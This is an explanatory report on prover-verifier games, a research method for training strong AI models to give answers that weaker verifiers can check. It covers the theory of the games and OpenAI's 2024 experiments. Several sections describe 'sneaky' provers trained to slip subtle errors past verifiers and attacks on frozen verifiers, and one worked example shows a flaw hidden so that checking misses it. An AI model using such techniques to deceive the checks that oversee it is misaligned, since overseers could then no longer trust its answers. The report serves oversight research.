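# Prover-verifier games: training AI models to give answers that can be checked

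## The 2021 proposal and its kinship with debate

A prover-verifier game trains two AI models together so that the stronger one learns to give answers the weaker one can check. The stronger model, the prover, sends a message meant to convince the weaker model, the verifier, which decides whether to accept it. People trust the verifier but don't assume that the prover is honest. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, proposed the method. Three years later a team at OpenAI adapted it to language models that solve school mathematics problems, hoping to make the solutions easier for people to judge.

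The proposal addresses the problem that users may be unable to tell which of a system's answers are correct. If a model answers 95 out of 100 hard questions correctly, a user who cannot work out the answers cannot identify the five wrong ones, and so has to trust or doubt all 100 equally. More training for accuracy may reduce the number of errors, but it does not help the user find them. Anil and colleagues asked whether training could instead produce outputs that people can check, or that can be checked for them by algorithms that need less computation and are better understood. This question has become more pressing as models have advanced. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, call it critical that less capable systems can easily check what large language models produce.

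The 2021 paper illustrates the idea with a small visual task. Each picture is a ten-by-ten grid of red and blue squares, and the question is whether it contains a blue plus sign three squares across. The prover sees the whole grid, but the verifier can process only a portion of it, so the prover sends coordinates telling it where to look. If the verifier finds a plus there, it answers "yes". If the picture has no blue plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the patch that looks most like one, and the verifier checks it and answers "no". The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, because it checks the patch itself, and a false tip only sends it to a patch without a plus. The models learn this routine through training, and the prover's messages, which start out as meaningless numbers, acquire their meaning in the process.

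### Proofs as an exchange between two parties

The idea comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. One such problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list, such as −23, −8, 5, 11, 12, 17, add up to zero. With six numbers there are 63 groups to try, and with a hundred there are about 10³⁰. But anyone given the hint "11, 12 and −23" can check the sum in a moment. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has short evidence like this that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve quickly without a hint.

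Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are hard to solve, but nobody has published a proof. At the end of November 2026, Basu and Sabin (2026) still discussed a solution to "P versus NP" as a hypothetical in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

NP is lopsided because a "yes" comes with evidence, while nobody knows of a short hint that would prove a "no" for every list of numbers in which no group adds up to zero. So the checker in an NP problem accepts if it sees good evidence for "yes" and otherwise refuses.

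In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff extended the idea of proof to include conversation. In an interactive proof, the verifier can ask the prover questions and choose them at random. The usual illustration has a colour-blind verifier with two balls, which a prover says differ in colour. A written statement, however long, could not settle the matter, but the verifier can test the claim by hiding the balls, tossing a coin to decide whether to swap them, then showing them again and asking whether they were swapped. A prover who can see a difference is right every time, while one who is bluffing has to guess and has about a one in a million chance of getting through twenty rounds.

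A proof system of either kind has to meet two conditions. The first, completeness, means that some prover can always get the verifier to accept when the answer is correct. The second, soundness, means that no prover can get the verifier to accept when the answer is wrong. Neither is enough alone, because a verifier that accepts everything meets the first condition and one that rejects everything meets the second. Interactive proofs usually allow a small chance of error in both, such as the one-in-a-million chance that a bluffing prover succeeds.

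Anil and colleagues restated the pair in the vocabulary that machine learning uses for classifiers. Recall is the share of the true "yes" cases to which a model answers "yes". Precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are right. If 50 pictures out of 100 contain the plus, and the verifier says "yes" to 45 of those and to 5 of the others, its recall and precision are both 90%. The 2021 paper asks for two things:

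- **Possibility of perfect recall**: there is a prover that can help the verifier say "yes" to every true case.
- **Guarantee of perfect precision**: there is no prover that can trick the verifier into saying "yes" to a false one.

The "possibility" of recall requires only that one good prover exist, but the "guarantee" of precision must hold for every prover, including ones far more capable than the prover used to train the verifier.

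### What each player earns

The verifier's reward depends on giving the correct answer, while the prover's depends on getting the verifier to say "yes", even when the correct answer is "no".

Let p be the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Each player is trained to minimize a number called its loss. The prover's loss is −log p on every picture. The verifier's loss is −log p when the picture contains the plus (a true case) and −log(1 − p) when it does not (a false case). On a true case the two losses are equal, so anything that helps one player helps the other. On a false case, lowering one loss raises the other. If the prover has persuaded the verifier to set p = 0.9, the verifier's loss is about 2.3 and the prover's about 0.1; at p = 0.1 the values are swapped. The players therefore cooperate on true cases, as recall requires, and compete on false ones, as precision requires.

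If the prover were rewarded whenever the verifier was right, the two could settle on a private code. The prover would work out the answer and send, say, a 7 for "yes" and a 3 for "no", and the verifier would give the matching answer without checking anything. Accuracy would be perfect, but a dishonest prover could get a "yes" to any question by sending a 7. Anil and colleagues found that verifiers trained alongside fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. If the prover were instead rewarded only when the verifier was wrong, it would have no reason to send anything useful, and the verifier would do best to ignore it.

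The 2021 scheme is meant to keep the private code from lasting. A prover that gains from every "yes" would send the 7 on every picture, so the verifier would learn to ignore it. Only messages that the prover cannot fake, such as the coordinates of a real plus, should remain useful. Anil and colleagues proved that whether this works depends on which player commits to a strategy first.

The game requires training problems with known answers, because the verifier's loss is defined by the correct answer. It is a way to extend checking from those problems to new ones.

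### One prover or two debaters

The game most closely resembles debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks as the winner the agent that gave the most true and useful information. For example, suppose the agents, Alice and Bob, are asked for the best place for a holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge knows none of this at the start and only has to follow one line of argument to its end.

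Debate depends on an opponent who can expose lies. Irving and colleagues based the method on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, the threat of exposure keeps both agents honest. Anil and colleagues use one prover and described a different purpose. They wanted the game to discover a proof protocol, a rule for what counts as good evidence, whereas Irving and colleagues expected the adversary itself to provide robustness. In the picture task, the rule is that the prover sends coordinates and the verifier looks there.

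They felt closer to a later strand of the debate work. *Writeup*, a 2020 account of research at OpenAI, describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people debate tricky physics questions, looked for ways the dishonest side could win, and changed the rules to prevent them. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions or claimed afterwards to have meant whatever suited them, so the team let each debater cross-examine earlier versions of the other. Like a prover-verifier game, this was a search for rules of argument under which honesty wins, but it was done by people instead of by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks.

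The same team found a weakness in relying on an opponent to expose flaws. Their rules counted an argument as correct if the other debater could not show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore build an argument so large that the honest debater was sure it contained a mistake but could not find it. A prover-verifier game has no opponent who could fail in this way, but the verifier must spot bad proofs without help.

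The two methods also treat lying differently. Debaters choose which answer to argue for, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues considered it an advantage that nobody is rewarded for fooling the human. The 2021 prover has to argue for "yes" even when the truth is "no", so it is trained to deceive on half of a balanced set of problems. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), whose work at Oxford builds on the 2021 game, acknowledge this as a hazard of the whole approach, since a model that learns to mislead other models might also learn to manipulate people.

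Hammond and Adam-Day also set out how much each method could achieve in theory, with a judge or verifier limited to polynomial time:

| Protocol | Provers | Messages | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 prover-verifier game | 1 | one, then a verdict | NP |
| Debate | 2 | many | PSPACE |
| Hammond and Adam-Day's own basic protocol | 1 | many, in both directions | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, regardless of time. It contains all of NP and is widely believed to contain much more. One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a billion, which is too many for the judge to recount. But Alice must also say how many fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for one of the two halves must also be false, and Bob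 says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and after about thirty rounds they disagree over a single number, which the judge can test. In an NP proof, the prover has to put all the evidence into one message that the verifier can read. A debate examines only the branch in dispute, so it can settle questions whose full justification would be too long to write down.

The last row of the table shows that a single prover is enough, without a second debater, if the verifier can ask unpredictable questions and tolerate a small risk of being wrong, as with the two balls. But in the 2021 game, the prover sends one message and gets no reply, and the theory requires a verifier that no prover can ever fool. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that any problem with an interactive proof that strict is already in NP. Anil and colleagues had themselves compared their game to the simple notion of proof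 that defines NP. They added that a prover's message could in principle contain a whole neural network, which would then answer the verifier's questions.

This gap probably matters less than the table suggests. Irving and colleagues said that their complexity results were only analogies, and that they did not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) pointed out that the original result assumes an honest debater able to simulate an exponential number of steps, and designed protocols that need only a polynomial number. NP is also broad enough to include any task where a good solution is hard to find but easy to recognise, and producing a worked solution to a mathematics problem is at least similar.

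In OpenAI's 2024 version, described in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained one language model to play both a helpful prover, rewarded for convincing correct solutions, and a sneaky prover, rewarded for convincing incorrect ones. This resembles a one-round debate, but the judge never sees both sides at once, so the researchers considered it closer to "consultancy", in which a judge hears from a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer.

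Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and others in which human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Hammond and Adam-Day cite two 2024 studies with similar results. In one of them, by Arnesen and others, training the provers made the judge more accurate in debate but not in consultancy. Much of this evidence against relying on one speaker, though, comes from questions about a story, where the advisers' advantage over the judge is that they have read the text. In Kirchner and colleagues' mathematics problems, the verifier sees everything the prover sees but is less able. The lack of a second speaker may matter less there, because mistakes can be visible in a solution with all its steps written out.

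### What the 2021 paper promised

Anil and colleagues tested the game on only two very small tasks and acknowledged that these fell far short of their ambitions. They named three applications. If the verifier's design resembled human perception, the prover might learn to give proofs that people can interpret. The game might also teach networks features (internal representations of their input) that are useful for other tasks. And the work might help people interact safely with powerful systems they cannot trust. Their boldest idea, a suggestion for future research, was to apply the game to problems for which nobody yet knows a way to check answers and see whether it finds one.

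They also acknowledged that the method had yet to scale to harder problems. Their theorems describe exact equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. But real training reaches equilibrium only approximately, and they did not know how provers and verifiers behave near it. They warned that using a system before it reaches equilibrium could lead to unexpected behaviour.

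## What the theorems show, and under which assumptions

The guarantees that Anil and colleagues proved are about equilibria, and they hold only for some orders of play. To state them exactly, let v be the verifier's strategy, so that v(y | x, z) is the probability it gives to answer y after receiving problem x and message z. Let π be the prover's strategy, which turns each problem into a message. For a neural network, choosing a strategy means settling on a set of weights. In these symbols, the two losses are:

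- Verifier: Lᵥ(v, π) = E[−log v(y | x, z)], where y is the correct answer
- Prover: Lₚ(v, π) = E[−log v(1 | x, z)], where 1 means "yes"

E stands for the average over problems and over the messages that π produces for them.

The pair (v*, π*) is a Nash equilibrium if v* minimizes Lᵥ(v, π*) and π* minimizes Lₚ(v*, π), so each strategy is the best reply to the other. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits first, and the other (the follower) gives its best reply. If the verifier leads, it chooses the v that minimizes Lᵥ(v, π*(v)), where π*(v) is the prover's best reply to v. An examiner who publishes the marking scheme in advance is in a similar position, because students will study whatever earns marks.

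### Eight orders of play

The players can commit at the same time, or either can go first. The problem can also arrive before, between or after their choices. A player that commits before the problem arrives needs a strategy for every problem, while one that commits afterwards only has to deal with the problem at hand. This gives eight possible orders, and Anil and colleagues worked out what equilibrium means in each:

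| Order | Is every sound and complete protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | yes | yes | none |
| Verifier, problem, prover | yes | yes | none |
| Both players together, problem | yes | no | coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, problem | no | no | flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
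| Problem, both players together | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the problem is set before the verifier commits to a strategy. For example, if a verifier is trained on a single picture whose correct answer is "yes", it can reach zero loss by learning to answer "yes" to everything, without checking anything.

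"Flood-the-zone" is named after the media tactic of putting out so much disinformation that people cannot tell what is true. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn exactly how informative each message is. Informative messages then help the prover on true cases but hurt it more on false ones. Suppose half the cases are true, and measure losses in bits (logarithms to base 2). If the messages are useless, the verifier does best to give "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time, and the prover loses 1 bit per problem. If the messages let the verifier answer 0.9 on half of the problems and 0.1 on the other half, the prover loses 0.15 bits on each problem in the first half and 3.3 on each in the second, an average of 1.7. The prover therefore does better by sending useless messages. This result depends on the curve of the logarithm. If the prover's loss fell in a straight line as the probability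 of "yes" rose, both averages would be equal and the prover would have no reason to prefer useless messages.

The coordination problem arises when the players choose their strategies simultaneously. If the verifier ignores all messages and the prover sends only noise, neither gains by changing strategy alone, because good messages would be ignored and listening would yield only noise. This useless outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

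### Why the verifier should commit first

Anil and colleagues illustrate the effect of order with a small game. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is "yes" if it is 1. The verifier cannot use the input directly and has to rely on the prover's message. The prover can either reveal the input or always send an uninformative 2. In the paper, the verifier can answer with certainty, which makes some of the prover's losses infinite. The figures below are this report's own illustration, which limits the verifier's answers to between 0.05 and 0.95.

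| Prover's loss, in bits | Prover reveals the input | Prover always sends 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover commits first, and the verifier adapts | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Verifier has already committed to accepting only a 1 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

If the prover reveals the input, its loss is 0.07 bits when the input is 1 and 4.3 bits when it is 0, so the average is 2.2 in both rows. Its loss from revealing nothing depends on the order of play. When the prover commits first, the verifier adapts to an uninformative prover by answering 0.5. The prover then loses only 1 bit, so it reveals nothing. When the verifier has already committed to accepting only a 1, it answers 0.05 to every 2, which gives the prover a loss of 4.3 bits, so the prover does better by revealing the input.

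The term "coordination problem" is also not quite accurate in this example, because only the verifier would gain from moving to the better equilibrium. The prover's loss is 1 bit when both players are stuck with useless messages and 2.2 bits under the honest protocol.

The general proof for the two successful orders follows the same logic. If a sound and complete verifier faces a prover that sends valid proofs, the verifier's loss is zero, so it cannot improve. The prover cannot fool the verifier on false cases and already succeeds on true ones, so it cannot improve either. This half of the argument also holds when the players commit simultaneously.

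The other half requires the verifier to commit to its rule first. If the rule is flawed, then on some problem either the prover can fool the verifier or no prover can convince it, so the verifier's loss is above zero. The verifier would have done better by committing to a flawless rule, because the prover would then have responded with valid proofs, so a flawed rule cannot be part of an equilibrium. This argument fails when the players commit simultaneously, because switching to a flawless rule doesn't help a verifier whose prover is still sending noise.

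It follows that every verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. Anil and colleagues used this to avoid the heavy computation that Stackelberg equilibria usually require, training for a Nash equilibrium instead. They then used a frozen-verifier test to check whether they had reached one of the good equilibria. In this test, they stopped training the verifier and kept optimising the prover, or its individual messages, to see whether anything could fool the verifier.

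In some games, however, the prover can safely lead. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyses a form of debate in which a prover, Alice, commits to her strategy before an estimator, Bob. An Alice who always gives correct answers beats any Bob, so she can safely commit first. To guard against a dishonest Alice, the proof constructs a Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which is possible only once her strategy is fixed. This Bob does not need much more computation than Alice.

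### What the 2021 results assume

Anil and colleagues assume that the available strategies include a sound and complete verifier. Their theorem shows that, under this assumption and with the right order of play, only such verifiers can occur at equilibrium. The assumption is easy to accept for the list-of-numbers problem, where checking a hint only takes addition. It is much less obvious that a small network can implement a flawless rule for judging written arguments.

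Training also may not find a good equilibrium, even when one exists. Anil and colleagues proved convergence only for a toy task called the binary erasure channel, an extended version of the 0-or-1 game. The prover can send one of several blank tokens at any time, but it can send "1" only if the input is 1 and "0" only if it is 0, so a "1" proves that the input is 1.

Suppose the prover begins by sending blanks half the time on either input. The verifier learns to accept "1", reject "0" and answer 0.5 to a blank. The prover then does better to send "1" on input 1 and a blank on input 0. As it does so more often, a growing share of the blanks comes from input 0. Once the prover sends "1" for nine out of ten 1s and never sends "0", only one blank in eleven comes from a 1, and the verifier learns to reject blanks too. Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches this protocol from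 any start in which the prover gives some probability to every token it can send.

They also proved that if the prover leads, gradient descent converges to a prover that sends only blanks. A leading prover takes into account that revealing more 1s will make its blanks less convincing. For the two orders in which the verifier leads, they reported only local convergence on this channel, that is, from starting points close to the equilibrium.

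The main convergence proof, which is for players who commit together, requires the verifier to learn much faster than the prover. The standard method for finding a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium instead requires the prover to learn much faster, so that it stays close to its best reply while the verifier changes slowly and adjusts for how the prover will respond. Hammond and Adam-Day describe this method, citing a 2020 result by Fiez and others.

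The two results do not contradict each other. In the 2021 proof, each player's update treats the other's current strategy as fixed, so the slow prover does not act as a leader. Still, the proof gives little reason for confidence in the slow-verifier method. That method also needs a correction term that takes too much computation for a large prover. Hammond and Adam-Day mention an approximation that needs less computation, but it may fail to converge.

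### OpenAI's theorem for helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar result for a verifier that judges written solutions. The verifier gives each solution a score v between 0 and 1, and its loss is averaged equally over solutions from the helpful and sneaky provers. A solution fits the prover's role if it is correct and comes from the helpful prover, or incorrect and comes from the sneaky one. The reward r(v, q) depends on the verifier's score and on q, which is 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 if it does not. It has to meet two conditions:

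- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂. A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that does not, however convincing the other is.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

For example, a reward of 1 + v for solutions that fit the role and 0 for all others meets both conditions. Multiplying q by v would not, because a sneaky prover facing a verifier that rejects every wrong solution would earn 0 whether it played its role or not.

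The theorem lets the provers use any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. Under these conditions, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they belong to a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. Completeness is more demanding here than in the 2021 paper, because the helpful prover must solve every problem correctly as well as convince the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues note that their assumptions about the losses and rewards are looser than the 2021 paper's.

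But the proof has a gap for weak verifiers. It assumes that the verifier's loss at equilibrium is zero to show that equilibrium implies completeness and soundness. This is true if the verifier can learn a rule that accepts at least one correct solution to every problem and no incorrect ones. Such a rule must exist if the verifier has no limits, but the game is meant for a verifier weaker than the prover, which may not be able to learn one.

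Suppose only two solutions are available, one correct and one with a subtle slip, and a small verifier cannot tell them apart. The helpful prover sends the correct one and the sneaky prover sends the other. The verifier's best option is to score both at 0.5. No player can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium, but it is neither complete nor sound. The theorem therefore does not show that a weak verifier can check a strong prover. Kim and Lee's proof for a later variant of the game also relies on zero verifier loss.

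Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged other differences between the theorem and their experiments. Language models choose their words partly at random, and they can represent only some of the possible rules for producing solutions. Training neural networks is also not guaranteed to find a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently, and the researchers aimed for an approximate, local one.

### Verifiers that sometimes make mistakes

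The 2021 theorems require a verifier that never errs, whereas interactive proofs allow some error. Let ε_c be the verifier's highest chance of rejecting a true case when the prover is honest, and ε_s its highest chance of accepting a false case, whatever the prover does. Hammond and Adam-Day call a proof system valid if ε_c + ε_s is less than 1. The verifier is then more likely to accept any true case than any false one, so it can tell them apart by repeating the exchange and counting how often it accepts.

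In the 2021 game, the prover's messages cannot be random, and the verifier mixes fixed rules, at least one of which must be flawless. Hammond and Adam-Day state in Proposition 7 that when these restrictions are relaxed, a verifier-leading equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof.

In their counterexample, the verifier must decide whether a number from 0 to 3 is odd. The prover sends a number as its message, using one of three fixed strategies. The verifier always accepts a 1, accepts a 2 with probability 5/8 and a 0 with probability 3/8, and never accepts a 3. If the prover sends 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, the verifier accepts every odd number. None of the three strategies can get an even number accepted with a probability above 5/8. The total error is therefore 0 + 5/8, and the proof is valid. Yet it is not an equilibrium, because the verifier is imperfect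 and the prover can exploit this by sending 2 when the number is 2. This raises its chance of a false "yes" from 3/8 to 5/8 without changing the result for odd numbers.

The other half of the counterexample does not work as printed. Hammond and Adam-Day describe an invalid equilibrium in which the prover sends every number unchanged. But the verifier always accepts a 1 and only sometimes accepts a 3, so the prover would do better to send 1 when the number is 3. In the game with the strategies given, the verifier's best commitment is to accept 1 always and to accept 0 and 2 each half the time. The total error is then 1/2, which is valid.

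A simpler example, added for this report, suggests that the claim itself is still right. Problem A comes up 60% of the time and problems B and C 20% each, and only C deserves a "yes". The verifier can mix three rules: accept B and C, accept A and C, or reject everything. The first two rules work only with a message from the prover, which always sends it because it wants a "yes". Mixing these two rules equally gives a valid proof, since the verifier always accepts C and accepts A and B half the time each. Its average loss is 0.8 bits. The verifier can reduce this to 0.4 bits by mixing "accept B and C" equally with "reject everything". It then always gets the common problem A right, but it no longer distinguishes the rarer problems B and C, accepting each half the time. The total error is 1, so the equilibrium is not a valid proof.

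Hammond and Adam-Day's repair makes the losses depend on the worst case instead of the average, and lets the verifier question the prover over several rounds. W₁ is the verifier's highest chance of error on any true case, and W₀ is its highest chance of error on any false case. The verifier minimizes W₁ + W₀, and the prover minimizes W₁ − W₀. In the example with A, B and C, the verifier would now choose the valid mixture, because its W₁ + W₀ is 0.5 instead of 1.

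They proved that in this repaired game, a pair of strategies is a valid proof system if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. The approximation is loose. If the best possible protocol has a total error of 0.1, the prover's loss can be almost 0.9 above its minimum and the pair still counts as an equilibrium. They set the tolerances this way so that the equilibria match the proof systems whose total error is below 1. The theorem is therefore mainly useful for turning the definition of a valid proof into a target for training methods.

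Minimizing the worst-case loss is difficult because it depends on problems that may not be in the training data. One option is to minimize the average loss on the training examples and hope that this also limits the worst-case loss. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that this works if the worst error on the examples is close to the worst error overall, and the verifier with the lowest average loss also has nearly the lowest worst-case loss on those examples. They note that these conditions do not always hold.

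The alternative is to add a third player that searches for the true case and the false case on which the verifier does worst. This gives the same equilibria, but the extra player must be able to produce any problem, and computing the losses requires the correct answer to each one. Hammond and Adam-Day named both worst-case losses and Stackelberg equilibria as obstacles when they presented the work at a conference in 2025, and they used simpler training methods in their own experiments.

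## Experiments with machine verifiers

The teams that have trained prover-verifier games used simpler methods than the theorems require, so only testing can show whether their verifiers are hard to fool. A verifier's accuracy during training is weak evidence, because the prover's messages may reveal the correct answer through an incidental pattern, such as slightly larger numbers when the answer is "yes". Anil and colleagues call this pattern the prover's "tell". A verifier that has learned the tell can be accurate without checking anything, but it loses that accuracy with a prover whose messages follow a different pattern.

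The frozen-verifier test is meant to detect a verifier that relies on a tell in the prover's messages. Anil and colleagues retrained the prover for another 500 steps in one version of the test and optimised its messages directly for up to 300 steps in the other. A verifier that relies on a tell should fail against both attacks, because the attacker can copy the tell.

### The toy tasks of 2021

Anil and colleagues ran the test on two tasks. The first was the binary erasure channel, in which the prover chose from 16 tokens. The second was the picture task, in which every grid contains exactly one plus, either red or blue. The paper's text uses red for "yes", but its illustrations use blue. The prover sends 32 numbers, which the verifier converts into positions for four small windows on the picture. The verifier then bases its decision on what appears in the windows.

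Before starting the picture game, the researchers briefly trained the prover to solve the task itself, and it reached about 80% accuracy. Its first messages then carried some information, so the verifier was less likely to learn to ignore them. This brief training is a practical remedy for the coordination problem, but training the prover fully beforehand made the results worse.

For comparison, they also trained verifiers alongside cooperative provers, which always argued for the correct answer. The table gives the share of false cases that each frozen verifier still rejected under attack.

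| Task and attack | Trained in the game | Trained with a cooperative prover |
|---|---|---|
| Channel, retrained prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Channel, optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Picture, retrained prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Picture, optimised messages | 0.99 | 0.0 |

Recall was 1.0 in every case, so the game-trained verifiers didn't achieve their scores by rejecting everything. The original tables label these scores "precision" in their headings but "specificity" in their captions. Specificity, the share of false cases that a verifier rejects, must be the correct term because some of the scores are zero. A verifier that says "yes" to everything on a balanced set of problems has a specificity of 0 but a precision of 0.5.

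The two kinds of training gave very different results, but the near-perfect scores result from selection. On the channel, the researchers kept training until the frozen verifier scored 1.0 on both measures. On the picture task, they reported the best of four runs, at the point in training where the frozen verifier did best against optimised messages, and they noted that its performance fluctuated throughout. The experiments therefore show that the game can produce a robust verifier on a very small problem, but not how reliably it does so. Anil and colleagues also noted that the verifier may accept false proofs that their attacks failed to find.

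### How checkability training works

Kirchner and colleagues moved the game from pictures to school mathematics, with written solutions as the messages. Their provers and verifiers were models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, lightly trained on mathematical text. In the main runs, the verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute (the calculation used to build the original model). The problems came from GSM, a public collection of grade-school word problems, and the team added 100,000 more generated with ChatGPT. They split the training problems in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same ones.

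A program marked each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one. "Correct" therefore means that the answer is right, even if the reasoning isn't. Each round of training then had four steps:

1. Collect solutions to the verifier's problems, half of them correct and half incorrect. In the first round they come from the original prover, and in later rounds from a mixture of the original and all the provers trained so far.
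2. Train a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem.
3. Train a fresh prover by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out solutions and receives a reward for each. The prompt puts it in the helpful or the sneaky role at random. In the sneaky role, it asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
4. Add the new prover's solutions to the mixture and start again from the original models.

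Step 2 trains the verifier by treating the gap between its scores for two solutions as a prediction of which one is correct. A gap of 0 means the two are equally likely to be correct, and a gap of 2 means the higher-scoring one has about an 88% chance. The mixture of solutions is all that carries over between rounds, so a later verifier can be harder to fool only because it has trained on more of the provers' earlier misleading solutions.

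The prover's reward depends on how convincing a solution is compared with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. The average score is first subtracted from each. If the score is still above zero, the prover earns that amount when the solution fits its role and loses it when it does not. Every other solution earns −1. Suppose there are four solutions with centred scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2:

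| Centred score | Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | correct | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | incorrect | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | either | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | either | −1 | −1 |

The reward rule breaks a condition of the researchers' own theorem, which requires every solution that fits the prover's role to earn more than every solution that does not. A helpful prover would lose 0.5 for a wrong solution with a centred score of 0.5, but 1 for a correct solution with a below-average score. Kirchner and colleagues chose the rule deliberately, to prioritise convincing the verifier over fitting the role.

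They also tried a stricter reward that was closer to the theorem. It gave the verifier's score to any solution that fitted the role and a flat −2 to any other. This worked worse. If the verifier is improving, the sneaky prover should need more training steps to fool it in each round, but under the stricter reward the number fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose again only from round 5.

This probably happened because the two roles drifted into different styles of writing. Helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly incorrect, so a verifier that can recognise the style doesn't need to check the mathematics. To test this, the researchers trained a very small model to guess which role had produced a solution. Under the stricter reward, it could easily tell the two apart throughout training. Under the main reward, it could do so almost perfectly by the end of the first round,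 but no better than chance in the last. A recognisable style is the same problem as the 2021 "tell", but now in the prose. Kirchner and colleagues left open the possibility that better settings or more rounds would have made the stricter reward work.

### How hard the verifiers were to fool

Under the main reward, the prover became more convincing in both roles within each round, until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. It took more training steps to reach that point with each round. This was encouraging but ambiguous, because one network played both roles, and learning to be helpful might have slowed its progress at being sneaky.

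The researchers therefore ran their own frozen-verifier test, training separate provers that were always sneaky. They used three rewards: the main one, the stricter one, and one for a high score regardless of correctness. Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool, and larger verifiers were also more robust. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps on a version from any round after the first. When it had a thousandth, it remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

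In another test, the verifier had to choose the best of many solutions to a problem, half of them correct. The more solutions there are, the more likely it is that a wrong one will get a high score by chance. Verifiers from later rounds chose a correct solution more often when each judged solutions from its own round's helpful prover. Clearer solutions may explain part of this improvement, along with better verifiers, because the solutions and the verifiers changed together.

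The wrong solutions that still got through became harder to spot. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives an example problem in which Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. Shawna is therefore 9 and her father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36, an error that a reader can catch by checking the arithmetic. In round 3, it wrote that Shawna was 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the solution uses "five times" for Shawna's age as well as her father's, and a reader has to go back to the question to find that mistake.

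These are two chosen examples, but Kirchner and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked GPT-4 to rate short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average score rose over the rounds while the worst portion of each solution still scored very low, which means the solutions were becoming sound apart from one local flaw. Training that makes the verifier harder to fool thus also makes the prover better at hiding mistakes, at least in its sneaky role.

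### The size of the verifier

Training behaved much the same for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover learned to write nonsense. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father consisted largely of promises to define "useful concepts", and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round.

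Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions. When the verifier is as large as the prover, the sneaky prover can more easily predict its mistakes. They could not rule out that the failures with the smallest and largest verifiers were partly due to poor tuning, because they had tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size and used the same mixture for the others.

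Kirchner and colleagues used only one dataset, made up of easy problems with fairly standard solutions. Like the 2021 game, their method needs known answers for training. The attacks all came from the same family of models as the helpful prover and used variants of the same training. The team described these attacks as "far from complete" and did not try the common techniques for attacking language models, such as searching for odd strings of text that disrupt a model's judgment.

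### Letting the verifier ask questions

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on the same tasks. These protocols included the 2021 game, debate and their own designs, in which the verifier questions either one prover or two that cannot communicate. The first task was to decide whether two small graphs (networks of points and lines) are the same apart from the labelling of the points. They limited the verifier's design so that it could not solve every case alone.

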